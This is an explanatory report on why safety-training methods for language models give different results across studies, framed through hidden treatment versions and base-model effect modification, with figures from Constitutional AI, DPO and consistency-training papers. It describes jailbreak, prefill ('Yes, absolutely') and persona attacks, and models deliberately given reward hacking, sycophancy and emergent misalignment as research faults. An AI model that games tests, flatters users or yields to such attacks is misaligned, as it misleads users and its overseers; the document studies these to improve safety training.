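# Hidden treatment versions and base-model effect modification in AI safety training

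## Base models, safety training and what "it works" claims

Developers of language models usually give them some training meant to make their behaviour safer. A named method that succeeds in one study may disappoint in another that applied it to a different model. One example is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. A model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers using a short list of written principles, trains on the rewritten answers, and then trains again on an AI system's judgements about which of two answers is better. With models of 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this produced an assistant that crowdworkers preferred to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the method to Llama 3-8B, a much smaller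 model from Meta. The share of attack prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, but the helpfulness score also fell, by 9.8%, and the trained model sometimes ended its answers by repeating the same polite sentences over and over. Zhang blamed the model's size, which may be right, but size was not the only difference between the two studies.

### From pretraining to safety training

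Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. It adjusts a network's parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

The base model is the model to which researchers apply the safety training. It is usually a model that has only been pretrained, but it can be one that somebody has already tuned. Zhang first trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, then measured the effect of constitutional AI against that instruction-tuned model, which is therefore the base model in the comparison. The main experiments in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) start from models with even more prior training. The researchers took finished chat models, removed their tendency to refuse, and then trained them for safety again.

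Safety training comes in a few main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate safe responses from a curated set of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes as the dominant method, people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. A reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback works the same way, except that an AI system compares the answers. Bai and colleagues combined the two, using AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model directly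 on the preferred and rejected answers, with a simple loss function and no reinforcement learning.

These names refer to families of procedures. To run any such procedure, a researcher has to choose the data, objective, algorithm, settings, prompt format and stopping rule, which together make up the recipe. Different recipes with the same method name are versions of that method.

### The effect of a recipe on a base model

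Statisticians describe a treatment's effect on a single case by comparing two potential outcomes, the result the case would show with the treatment and the result it would show without it. For Zhang's Llama, the harmful-response rate is 42% with the training and 71% without it, so the effect of that training run on that model is −29 percentage points.

A patient either takes a drug or does not, so researchers never observe both outcomes in the same patient. With a model they can, by copying the parameters, training only one copy and testing both. The measured effect still depends on the control, so a study has to state what "without safety training" means. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" variant of OpenAI's model GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful queries. The researchers had also trained this variant to answer every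 query, so comparing it with the ordinary GPT-4o would mix the effect of safety training with the effect of training to answer everything.

Chance also affects the result of training. A training run involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. The same recipe with a different seed gives a somewhat different model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. This was ordinary fine-tuning, not safety training, and harmfulness rose every time. But the scores varied from seed to seed, in some cases substantially when the answers were also generated with randomness.

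So the effect of a recipe should be an average. Write Y(k, m) for the harmful-response rate after a run of version k on base model m, and Y(0, m) for the rate under the control. Then

τ(k, m) = E[Y(k, m)] − E[Y(0, m)],

where E is the expected value over seeds. With a harmful-response rate as the measure, a negative τ means a safer model. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a base model gives harmful answers 40% of the time, and that five runs of one recipe bring it to 22, 25, 31, 38 and 44%. The average is 32%, so the estimate of τ is −8 points. A researcher who made only the first of these runs would announce a drop of 18 points. A researcher who made only the last would report that the method does harm.

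König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a definition of the same form, which they call the recipe-specific treatment effect:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

Here y is the outcome, a is a change to the way a model is made, and ∅ stands for leaving things as they are. The vocabulary clashes a little. Their "recipe" ψ is the whole setup that the change modifies, including architecture and training data, so ψ does the work of m above and their treatment a does the work of k. They also count the seeds as part of ψ, which leaves their expectation to cover only the variation that nobody controls, whereas τ(k, m) averages over seeds on purpose. What the two definitions share is the index: an effect belongs to a particular treatment on a particular starting point. (Both also presume consistency, the assumption that the outcome observed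 under a treatment is the one outcome which that treatment's name refers to.)

König and colleagues also describe the ideal experiment for measuring such an effect, which is to train many models with the treatment and many without, then compare the averages. Nobody can afford to do this for changes to the pretraining of the largest models. Safety training usually costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs, so the experiment is much more feasible there, though still uncommon.

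### Four claims in one phrase

With this in hand, "method X works" turns out to be short for at least four different claims:

1. This trained model is safer than its control.
2. This recipe makes this base model safer on average over seeds, that is, τ(k, m) < 0.
3. This recipe does so on most base models: k stays fixed, and τ(k, m) < 0 for most m.
4. Most of the recipes called X do so: τ(k, m) < 0 for most versions k that go by the name.

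A claim about one trained model is the easiest to support. One run is enough, provided that the trained model and the control face the same prompts and there are enough prompts to keep measurement error small. For a company about to release that model, this may be the only claim that matters. Zhang's 71% and 42% are evidence of this kind, but they cannot show how a second run would have gone. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made the general point in *The MultiBERTs* about BERT, an earlier language model that thousands of papers had studied through a single released copy. Findings on one copy hold for that copy but may not hold for the procedure that made it.

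To move from the artifact to the recipe, one needs repeated runs. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT afresh 25 times and recommended a paired comparison, in which each model that receives an intervention is set against the same pretrained checkpoint without it, with the differences then averaged. Pairing removes whatever was peculiar about the starting point. (Their seeds include those of pretraining, so their average runs over many base models of one design. For τ(k, m) the base model stays put and only the seed of the safety training changes.)

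Published evidence often stops short of this. In one set of comparisons, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports the effect of presenting the DPO training data in stages, on three released chat models and three benchmarks, with a "single run per combination". The largest change was a fall in harmful responses from 6.7% to 3.8%, for Llama 3-8B on one benchmark. With one run each, we can't tell how much of that 2.9-point drop would remain with a new seed. None of the nine combinations of model and benchmark got worse, which is some reassurance, but in five of them ordinary DPO had already reduced harmful responses to zero or nearly zero, leaving little room for improvement. These figures compare staged DPO with ordinary DPO, so they don't measure the effect of DPO itself.

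Claiming that a recipe works on most base models requires testing it on a sample of base models, with repeated runs on each, and having some idea of what population the sample represents. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) partly meets this standard. It reports safety gains from its method on two sizes of Llama 3.2 and one of Qwen 2.5, with little variation between independent runs. This is decent evidence about those three models but weak evidence about most base models. If the method helped only half of all base models, three models chosen independently would still all show gains one time in eight. The real chance is higher here, because the two Llama models are closely related and so likely to give similar results.

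The same technique can also help some models and harm others. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training prompts, so that the model is less inclined to show the trait when nobody asks for it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares training with and without it on three models, averaging over three seeds. With the technique, the trigger rate, where lower is better, fell from 54.2% to 43.9% for Qwen and from 38.7% to 28.7% for Gemma, but rose from 1.7% to 13.9% for OLMo. OLMo's low starting rate left almost no room for improvement, which explains why the rate didn't fall but hardly explains a rise of 12 points. A laboratory that worked only with OLMo would have concluded, correctly for that model, that the technique backfires. Averaging over models can hide such differences. For example, effects of −30, +2 and +2 points would average to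 about −9, even though the recipe makes two of the three models slightly worse. König and colleagues warn that studies which pool many public models estimate an average of this sort.

Base models that differ only in their pretraining run can fail at different rates on jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in some trick, even after the same safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training, with two seeds each, to 75 base models of one size and architecture. The models came from 25 pretraining corpora, with three pretraining runs on each corpus. The researchers then measured how often each model failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the particular base model within its corpus for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for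 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide (16% to 59% for the base model), but a single model was clearly a poor stand-in for others trained on the same corpus, since its rate estimated the corpus average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. These results don't show that τ varies from model to model, because the rates describe the models after safety training, and a base model that was worse to begin with may simply have stayed worse.

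The broadest claim, that most recipes called X work, needs a sample of recipes, and almost nobody collects one on purpose. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sorted 1,601 proposed safety methods by training method, add-on techniques and data. Of these, 63% used either a penalty for drifting or ordinary instruction data to keep the model near its original state, and nearly all mixed three sources of data. Two proposals labeled supervised fine-tuning could therefore differ in much of the data the model saw. A recipe from a well-regarded family can also make a model less safe. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a DPO variant with mixed-in data could raise the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This refutes the claim that every DPO recipe makes a model safer, but it does not settle whether most do.

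Conclusions about whether "constitutional AI" works also depend on which methods are given that name. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) asked each of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer a harmful prompt, criticise its answer and rewrite it. Harm fell sharply in the two models built on Llama and much less in Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The experiment involved no training, only self-critique at the moment of answering, so anyone counting the successes and failures of constitutional AI has to decide whether to include it.

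### Two explanations

Anthropic's positive result and Zhang's disappointing one do not strictly contradict each other, because each is primarily a finding about particular trained models. Part of the gap may be due to chance differences between random seeds, and part may come from the evaluations, since Anthropic relied on crowdworkers' comparisons and Zhang on benchmarks. But the gap might remain even with more training runs and a common test.

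One possible explanation is that the treatment has hidden versions. The two studies may have used the same name for training recipes that differed in some important way that readers did not take into account. Zhang, for example, used DPO in the second stage, where Anthropic had used reinforcement learning.

The other explanation is effect modification, meaning that the training was the same in every way that matters but affected the two base models differently. Zhang's remark about small models amounts to this explanation.

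The same two explanations come up for deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning about safety policies and a student model trains on the result. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tried seven teachers with six students and found that some safe, capable teachers aligned some students poorly. In the original work the model could be its own teacher, but several later studies used a different one. If one of these later studies gets a weaker result on a new student, that student may be harder to align, or the change of teacher may have changed the treatment.

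## Hidden versions: different treatments under one name

Whether a new teacher turns deliberative alignment into a different treatment depends on what counts as one treatment. Epidemiologists often face this question, since "exercise" and "breastfeeding" each cover many different things. They usually start from the statistician Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, explain it as the assumption that each individual has only one potential outcome under each treatment condition. The assumption fails if there is interference, meaning that one individual's treatment changes another's outcome, as when a vaccinated child protects her classmates. It also fails if the treatment comes in versions that act differently and the study doesn't record who got which. With language models, interference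 is rarely a worry because a laboratory can train each copy separately, but hidden versions are a constant worry.

Schwartz and colleagues imagine a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week and records whether they lose weight. Nobody notices that part of the bike path is hilly and part is flat. Some people would lose weight only on the flat, where they ride faster, and others only on the hills, where they work harder. For these people, the question "does cycling cause weight loss?" has no answer until somebody specifies the ride. The trial's result depends on how many riders in the study happened to get hills and on how many people in the population respond differently to the two rides.

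### One name, one outcome

Epidemiologists usually discuss the absence of hidden versions under the heading of consistency. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020) defines consistency to mean that if a unit received treatment a, its observed outcome equals Y(a), the outcome it would have had if somebody had set the treatment to a. This is a truism as long as a names a single thing, but if a is "cycling", Y(a) could be the outcome on the hills or on the flat. Cole and Frangakis connected consistency with the no-hidden-versions half of Rubin's assumption in 2009.

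In the same year VanderWeele wrote of treatment-variation irrelevance. A treatment may come in any number of versions, so long as the differences between them don't matter for the outcome. For a safety method X and a base model m, the condition is

E[Y(k, m)] = E[Y(k′, m)] for all versions k and k′ that go by the name X.

It compares expected values over seeds, as τ(k, m) does. Goetghebeur and colleagues allow for such comparisons, noting that consistency can be a claim about averages or distributions instead of single cases.

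If the condition fails, "the effect of X on m" is no longer one number, and the best one can do is average. VanderWeele and Hernán worked out the theory of treatments with multiple versions in 2013. Applied to safety training, the average is

τ(X, m) = Σₖ p(k) τ(k, m),

where p(k) is the share of runs of X on m that used version k. To see where this comes from, pick one of those runs at random. With probability p(k) it used version k, and its expected outcome is then E[Y(k, m)]. Averaging over k and subtracting the expected outcome under a common control gives the formula.

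In an invented example, version A lowers a model's harmful-response rate by 20 points and version B lowers it by 4. If 80% of runs use A, the average effect is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−4) = −16.8 points. A few years later, more developers choose B because it is cheaper, and only 30% of runs use A. The average effect is then −8.8 points. A reader of the literature would see the method's average effect fall by nearly half, even though the model and the effect of each version are unchanged. For this reason, Goetghebeur and colleagues limit any causal reading of such an average to settings with the same distribution of versions.

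A single study usually runs only one version, so it estimates τ(k, m) for that version k. Anyone who reads the result as "the effect of X" has assumed treatment-variation irrelevance, probably without noticing.

### What a method's name leaves open

Consistency training is a convenient place to look for such differences because researchers have varied its parts one or a few at a time. Its name is unrelated to the consistency assumption. It aims to make a model answer a prompt with a manipulative addition, such as a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak, as it would answer the clean prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to reproduce its own clean-prompt answer when it sees the manipulative prompt. Activation consistency training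 (ACT) trains the model's internal activations, rather than its answer, to be closer to those on the clean prompt when it sees the manipulative one.

The effect of fine-tuning can depend heavily on which model wrote the training data. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes, using either the model's own answers or answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model resisted wrong suggestions 86.0% of the time before training, 89.2% after training on its own answers, and 81.4% after training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with its own answers and to 66.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Calling both runs "supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy" would give one name to a version that helped and a version that did harm. But answers from another model are not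 always worse. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B against jailbreaks, answers from the previous Gemma generation cut the attack success rate on the ClearHarm benchmark from 88.8% to 3.9%, while the model's own answers cut it only to 33.7%.

The objective is the quantity that training minimises, and BCT and ACT have different objectives. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless, dangerous-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. ACT lowered attack success only to 52.2%, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests. Treatments with the same objective can also use different training algorithms. Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, conclude that consistency training works better on-policy, meaning on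 responses the model produces during training, than as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, especially on prompts unlike those in training.

In methods that use reinforcement learning, the reward model or AI judge that scores the answers can also vary. Two laboratories could run identical code and still reinforce different behaviour if one judge gives full marks to every refusal and the other marks down refusals of harmless questions. Written principles, as in constitutional AI, also matter because they guide the judge's preferences.

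Prompt format can determine how much of the prompt a method trains on. Irpan and colleagues found that ACT was unstable when it matched activations at every position, so they matched only the text that the clean and manipulative prompts share at the end. This shared ending includes the request if the jailbreak text comes before the request, but shrinks to almost nothing if the jailbreak text comes after it. The researchers report that matching only the shared ending made ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text after the request, though it still helped.

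The number of training steps determines how far the model can move from where it started. With too few steps, it may not learn to refuse, and with too many it may refuse everything. A stopping rule sets when a run ends and a selection rule sets which of several runs to keep, so both determine which trained model is evaluated. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on validation data. They attribute part of Gemini's loss of helpfulness under BCT to that rule, since other settings improved safety less but also reduced helpfulness less. If they had given helpfulness more weight, the same runs would have yielded a different "effect of BCT".

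### Four kinds of consistency training on the same models

Showing that versions matter requires varying the version while keeping the base model fixed. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with four kinds of consistency training in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They took BCT and ACT from earlier work and added two of their own. MLPCT matches the activations inside the network's feed-forward blocks, and AttCT matches the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They describe consistency training as "a family of choices" about the manipulation, the part of the model to match and the measure of disagreement. Africa and Mani (2026) count seven methods in the family in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

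For sycophancy, Gautam and colleagues applied all four variants to the same five instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which have 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each run made one pass over 4,000 prompts and updated only a small set of added weights. The experiments on other threats used different data and fewer models. The table gives the main results.

| Threat and measure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
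|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: susceptibility to wrong suggestions, untrained = 1 (five models) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Jailbreaks: attack success on ClearHarm (five models) | 35% | 36% | – | 37% | 27% |
| Persona attack: model takes on a harmful persona (one Gemma model) | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Prefill attack: added compliance, in points (Llama-3.1-8B) | 52 | 0 | 50 | – | 46 |
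| Frustration: highly distressed answers at turn 20 (Gemma-3-27B) | 62.4% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 88.8% | 84.8% |

In the persona attack, the prompt lists 32 harmless facts about somebody like Hitler, and the model starts to answer as that person. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer ("Yes, absolutely"), and the test measures how much more often the model then complies with harmful requests. In the frustration test, a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and a judge model rates the distress in each reply.

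The ranking of the variants changes from row to row. BCT is the weakest of the four against sycophancy but the only one that reduces frustration, which the other three increase. AttCT is the best against sycophancy and, on average, against jailbreaks, though that average includes Qwen3-4B, where attack success rose from 6% to 27%. Within each row, all the variants were applied to the same base models, so base-model differences cannot explain the gaps. Whether consistency training reduces frustration in Gemma therefore depends on the version used.

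In a prefill attack, the attacker's words come after the prompt. A token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations over the prompt are identical with and without the attack, and a method that matches those activations has nothing to correct. ACT and AttCT therefore got almost no training signal, whereas BCT compares the model's predictions at the positions the attack affects.

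These results need some care because the study itself has hidden versions. Its summary of results lists a perfect score for MLPCT against prefill attacks, but that score came from MLPCT combined with BCT, so the table has a dash for MLPCT there. The table also has a dash for ACT on jailbreaks, because Gautam and colleagues give an average for it but also state that they did not test it. The BCT recipe also varied between tests. Against prefill attacks, it included a small number of ordinary refusal examples, which may explain part of its success. Against frustration, it used 1,868 training pairs mixed one for one with ordinary instructions, while the three activation-based methods used 1,985 samples built in another way. Comparisons along a row are therefore reasonably clean but not perfect, and comparisons down the BCT column involve several recipes.

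The two studies also disagree about BCT itself, even on the same models. Irpan and colleagues found it as good as ACT against sycophancy. BCT raised the share of wrong suggestions that Gemma 3 27B resisted from 67.8% to 79.5%, and ACT raised it to 80.1%. In the later study, BCT hardly changed the same model's susceptibility on MMLU questions (from 0.451 to 0.413), while ACT reduced it to zero. On ClearHarm, BCT cut attack success from 76.4% to 11.0% in the earlier study, but attack success went from 49% to 51% in the later one. If both teams started from the same released model, as the names suggest, effect modification by the base model cannot explain the disagreement. The recipes differed in training data, in the weights that training could change, and in how the researchers chose the final run. But the tests must have differed too, since the untrained model's attack success was 76.4% in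 one study and 49% in the other. Hidden versions are therefore a good explanation, but the difference in tests is another possible one.

### Hidden versions of the control

An effect is a difference, and the other side of the difference can vary as well. In medicine this is often a minor concern. Donor livers vary in quality, so a liver transplant is a treatment with many versions, but going without a transplant has only one, as *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out. A model "without safety training" might be the untouched base model, or a copy that had the same amount of training on harmless material, or a chat model with its refusals removed. If studies use control c with frequency q(c), the average effect becomes

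Σₖ p(k) E[Y(k, m)] − Σ_c q(c) E[Y(c, m)],

and it can move because of q alone.

Gautam and colleagues used two controls in the frustration experiment, and the estimated effect of ACT depends on which one it is compared with. One was the untrained Gemma-3-27B, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on 1,868 ordinary instructions with no consistency objective. On maths puzzles, 89.3% of the untrained model's answers at turn 20 were highly distressed, compared with 46.7% for the instruction-tuned control and 86.7% after ACT. ACT therefore had almost no effect relative to no training, but raised the rate by 40 percentage points relative to ordinary training. On open-ended requests, the rates were 62.4% for the untrained model, 78.4% for the instruction-tuned control and 89.6% after ACT, so ACT looks worse against the untrained model (27 points higher) than against the instruction-tuned control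 (11 points higher).

Both controls are reasonable. The untrained model suits someone deciding whether to run ACT at all, while the instruction-tuned model helps separate what the consistency objective contributed from what any fine-tuning would have done. The problem arises when two papers both report "the effect of ACT" but use different controls.

### Which differences make a version?

Any two training runs differ in some way, even if only in the date or the machine. Schwartz and colleagues accept the same point about medicine, saying that all studies violate this part of SUTVA to some extent. If every difference made a new version, no result would apply to another run, and the concept of a version would be useless.

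VanderWeele's standard answer is that a difference makes a version only if it changes the outcome. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with MLPCT many times on the same 4,000 prompts, changing one setting at a time. The default settings cut susceptibility to wrong suggestions by 87%. Giving the layers unequal weight made almost no difference (86%). Updating more of the attention weights raised the reduction to 93%, and one alternative measure of the distance between activations lowered it to 33%. On this evidence, a paper needs to report the distance measure but can omit the layer weighting. Intuition can be wrong about which differences matter. The persona experiments trained one model with BCT on facts about Hitler and another on facts about Gandhi, and the two models' scores were identical.

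One objection to the label "hidden version" is that we learn which differences matter only by running the experiment, and by then the label is too late to help. Worse, the method's defenders can use it to excuse any disappointing replication, since they can always find some difference between the recipes. In a related dispute in epidemiology, *Authors' Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, written by critics of the demand for "well-defined interventions", argues that the notion of intervention behind that demand is itself not yet properly defined.

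That complaint has less force for safety training than for, say, obesity. A laboratory can publish its code, data and settings, which makes the intervention about as well defined as any in science. But it is still unclear which recipes may share a name, and on that point the complaint is partly right. Saying after the fact that there must have been a hidden version explains nothing unless it identifies a particular difference.

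A claim that a difference between versions does or doesn't matter should be stated as a hypothesis that could turn out false. It should name the part of the recipe, the base models, the outcome and the size of difference that would count. One might claim that the effects of two ways of weighting the layers on attack success differ by less than 3 points on each of five named models, or |τ(k, m) − τ(k′, m)| < 3. Someone defending a method that failed to replicate has to claim that a difference does matter, for example that the replication failed because of its distance measure, and then rerun it with the original measure. If the result doesn't improve, the distance measure doesn't explain the failure.

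Such hypotheses are sometimes wrong. Irpan and colleagues expected the choice between matching outputs and matching activations to matter a great deal, with ACT either proving too hard to train or clearly beating BCT. They report that the two did about equally well on sycophancy and that their expectation was wrong. Sometimes a reader can tell that a difference is relevant without an experiment. The argument about prefill attacks shows from the architecture alone that matching activations over the prompt can't work against them, so a reader could have classed that difference as relevant before anybody trained a model.

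A difference between versions may matter for one outcome but not for another. AttCT cut susceptibility on MMLU questions by 99%, and by 97% when Gautam and colleagues added a little general instruction data. On a second sycophancy test, susceptibility was more than four times as high with the added data (0.102 against 0.023). Whether a difference matters can also depend on the base model, so a test on Gemma-3-4B can justify using one name for two recipes only on that model.

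Defining the treatment more narrowly leaves fewer hidden versions, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that the finding then applies to less. "BCT with these 4,000 prompts, this learning rate and this library version" has hardly any hidden versions, but nobody else is likely to run it. A treatment's name should be broad enough to cover the variations that tests have shown not to matter, but no broader.

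### Is a new seed a new version?

When a recipe leaves the seed to chance, runs with different seeds are the same version, although the test above might seem to separate them because changing the seed can change the outcome, sometimes a lot. The condition for irrelevance compares expected values over seeds, and those stay the same whichever seed a particular run uses. The spread in outcomes is therefore part of that one version's effect, and more runs are needed to average over it.

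Training once and training five times to release the safest model are different recipes, even if the training code is identical. In the invented example whose five runs ranged from 22% to 44% harmful responses, the first recipe has an expected rate of about 32%, and the second has a lower one. A paper that reports only its best run has in effect used the second recipe, so a reader who follows its instructions once will, on average, get a worse model.

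Variation between random seeds also limits how finely anyone can distinguish versions. With one run per setting, the gap between 87% and 86% in the MLPCT experiments could be chance, and so could the gap between 87% and 93%. The drop to 33% is much harder to attribute to chance. Gautam and colleagues did train one model with two seeds and found similar loss curves, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than similar safety scores would be. Calling two recipes different versions requires a gap between their averages that is large compared with the spread between seeds. If the gap is small, they can be called the same version only if there were enough runs to detect a difference that mattered.

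## Effect modification: one treatment, different effects on different base models

Suppose that two laboratories really do run the same version of a method, against the same control, with the same test and enough seeds to average over, and harmful responses still fall further in one base model than in the other. That is effect modification. For a version k and base models m and n, it means that

τ(k, m) ≠ τ(k, n).

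Only the base model differs between the two sides of the comparison. The outcome being measured must also stay the same, since a method may reduce jailbreaks equally in two models but reduce sycophancy in only one.

In medicine, an effect modifier is usually a property of the patient, such as age. For base models it might be parameter count, which modifies the effect of version k if the average of τ(k, m) differs between models of different sizes. Finding a modifier does not show that changing that property would change the effect, because large models, for instance, usually differ from small ones in pretraining data too.

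### Properties of the base model that could matter

A model's size could change the effect of safety training in opposite ways. A small model may have too little capacity to learn safe behaviour without losing something else, which is roughly how Zhang explained the trouble with Llama 3-8B. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents devised safety training for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, gives this as one possible reason why the agents' best methods did hardly better than their middling ones in a separate audit. But Africa and Mani suggest that large models may carry out a bad strategy more coherently, so that some kinds of training reinforce it instead of disrupting it.

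The effect of safety training depends on the base model's pretraining data. A model pretrained on many refusals may need only a few examples to start refusing, while a model pretrained on almost none has to learn the behaviour from scratch. Training can also bring out behaviours learned in pretraining, which is one explanation for why even random rewards improve some models but not others.

Earlier tuning changes the answers that a model gives before the safety training starts. This matters most for methods that build their training data from those answers, where earlier tuning overlaps with how often the model already shows the wanted behaviour. BCT, for example, can teach honesty only if the model's answer to the clean prompt is honest. Africa and Mani use this to explain why BCT and ACT increased sycophancy in their models, which were already sycophantic, but reduced it in the models of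 Irpan and colleagues, which usually answered clean prompts without sycophancy. Similarly, reinforcement learning can't reward a refusal that the model never produces. But a model that already refuses nearly everything has little left to gain, so the effect of training may not keep growing as the wanted behaviour becomes more common in the base model.

### The verdict depends on the scale

So far τ has been a difference in percentage points. Using another scale can lead to a different conclusion from the same data. For example, one version might lower harmful responses from 60% to 30% on model m and from 10% to 5% on model n.

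| | Model m | Model n |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, before and after | 60% → 30% | 10% → 5% |
| Difference | −30 points | −5 points |
| Ratio of harmful rates | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio of safe rates | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| Odds ratio for a harmful response | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The odds of a harmful response are its probability divided by the probability of a safe one. For m, the odds fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, an odds ratio of about 0.29. For n, they fall from about 0.111 to 0.053, an odds ratio of about 0.47. The training therefore had a stronger effect on m when measured by differences or odds ratios, but the same effect on both models when measured by the ratio of harmful rates, since each rate halved. The ratios of safe rates differ between the models, even though they describe the same responses.

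This holds in general. If training multiplies the harmful rate p by the same factor r in both models, the difference is −(1 − r)p, which varies with p unless r = 1. So whenever a recipe has some effect on two models that started at different rates, there must be effect modification on the ratio scale, the difference scale, or both. Whether the base model modifies the effect can therefore be answered only for a specified scale.

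Whether a treatment's effect differs between models can depend on the measure used, except when the effect reverses direction. If training lowers the harmful rate in one model and raises it in another, the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio all show the reversal. For example, inoculation prompting lowered the trigger rate in Qwen and Gemma but raised it in OLMo, though this reversal could be due to chance.

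Papers don't always make clear whether a change is absolute or relative. Africa and Mani define their changes as percentage points, but in one side experiment they give a starting rate of 22.78% and a change of −39.0%. A rate of 22.78% can't fall by 39 points, so either the changes in that experiment are relative or the stated starting rate is wrong.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

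Model n's harmful rate could fall by at most 10 points, so this floor kept it from matching the 30-point drop in model m. A ceiling can also hide a training effect. A model that answers 99% of attack prompts may come much closer to refusing after training and still answer nearly all of them, so its harmful rate barely changes.

Ratios avoid the limit on differences, but they become unreliable near a floor. On a test of 200 prompts, a fall from 1% to 0.5% means one harmful answer instead of two. The ratio is again 0.5, but one more harmful answer after training would make it 1, and one fewer would make it 0. If the trained model gives no harmful answers, the ratio is zero whether the rate started at 60% or at 1%.

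*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* screens models before any training. It pairs a model with a type of failure only if the model scores between 0.05 and 0.9 on every relevant safety benchmark, where 1 is perfect. A model above 0.9 has too little room to improve, and one below 0.05 may lack an ability that the benchmark requires. This screening makes improvements easier to detect, but it also means the results describe models with plenty of room to improve.

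The best scale depends on the decision. A company choosing where to apply an expensive recipe should use differences, because it wants to know how many harmful responses the recipe will prevent. For a million attack prompts, training m prevents 300,000 and training n prevents 50,000. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the rate of harmful responses that remains after training, which a measure of the effect alone doesn't provide. That rate is 30% for m and 5% for n, so m is still more dangerous even though it improved more in absolute terms.

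The most useful scale for predicting the effect on a new model is the one on which the effect has varied least across earlier models. If the new model starts at 20%, a stable ratio of 0.5 predicts 10% after training. Subtracting the 30-point drop seen in m predicts −10%, which is impossible. Odds ratios never predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. They also have some theoretical appeal, because when a model chooses between complying and refusing on a single prompt, adding a fixed amount to its internal score for refusing multiplies the odds of compliance by a fixed factor. But prompts differ in difficulty, so the odds ratio calculated from average compliance over many prompts may not equal the factor that applied to each prompt.

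### Seven methods on 108 faulty models

Africa and Mani varied both the consistency training method and the base model in *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026. They first fine-tuned each model to have one of four known faults. In reward hacking, the model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by training on narrow bad examples, here risky financial advice. The sycophantic models agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the models with a spurious correlation rated restaurant reviews highly because they mentioned the ambiance. Africa and Mani then gave each faulty model some form of consistency training and measured how its fault changed. In this report's notation, the faulty model is the base model m, and the control is the same model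 before consistency training.

The 108 faulty models come from only seven original models. Five of these, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, received each fault with five seeds, which makes 100. The other eight come from two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which received each fault once.

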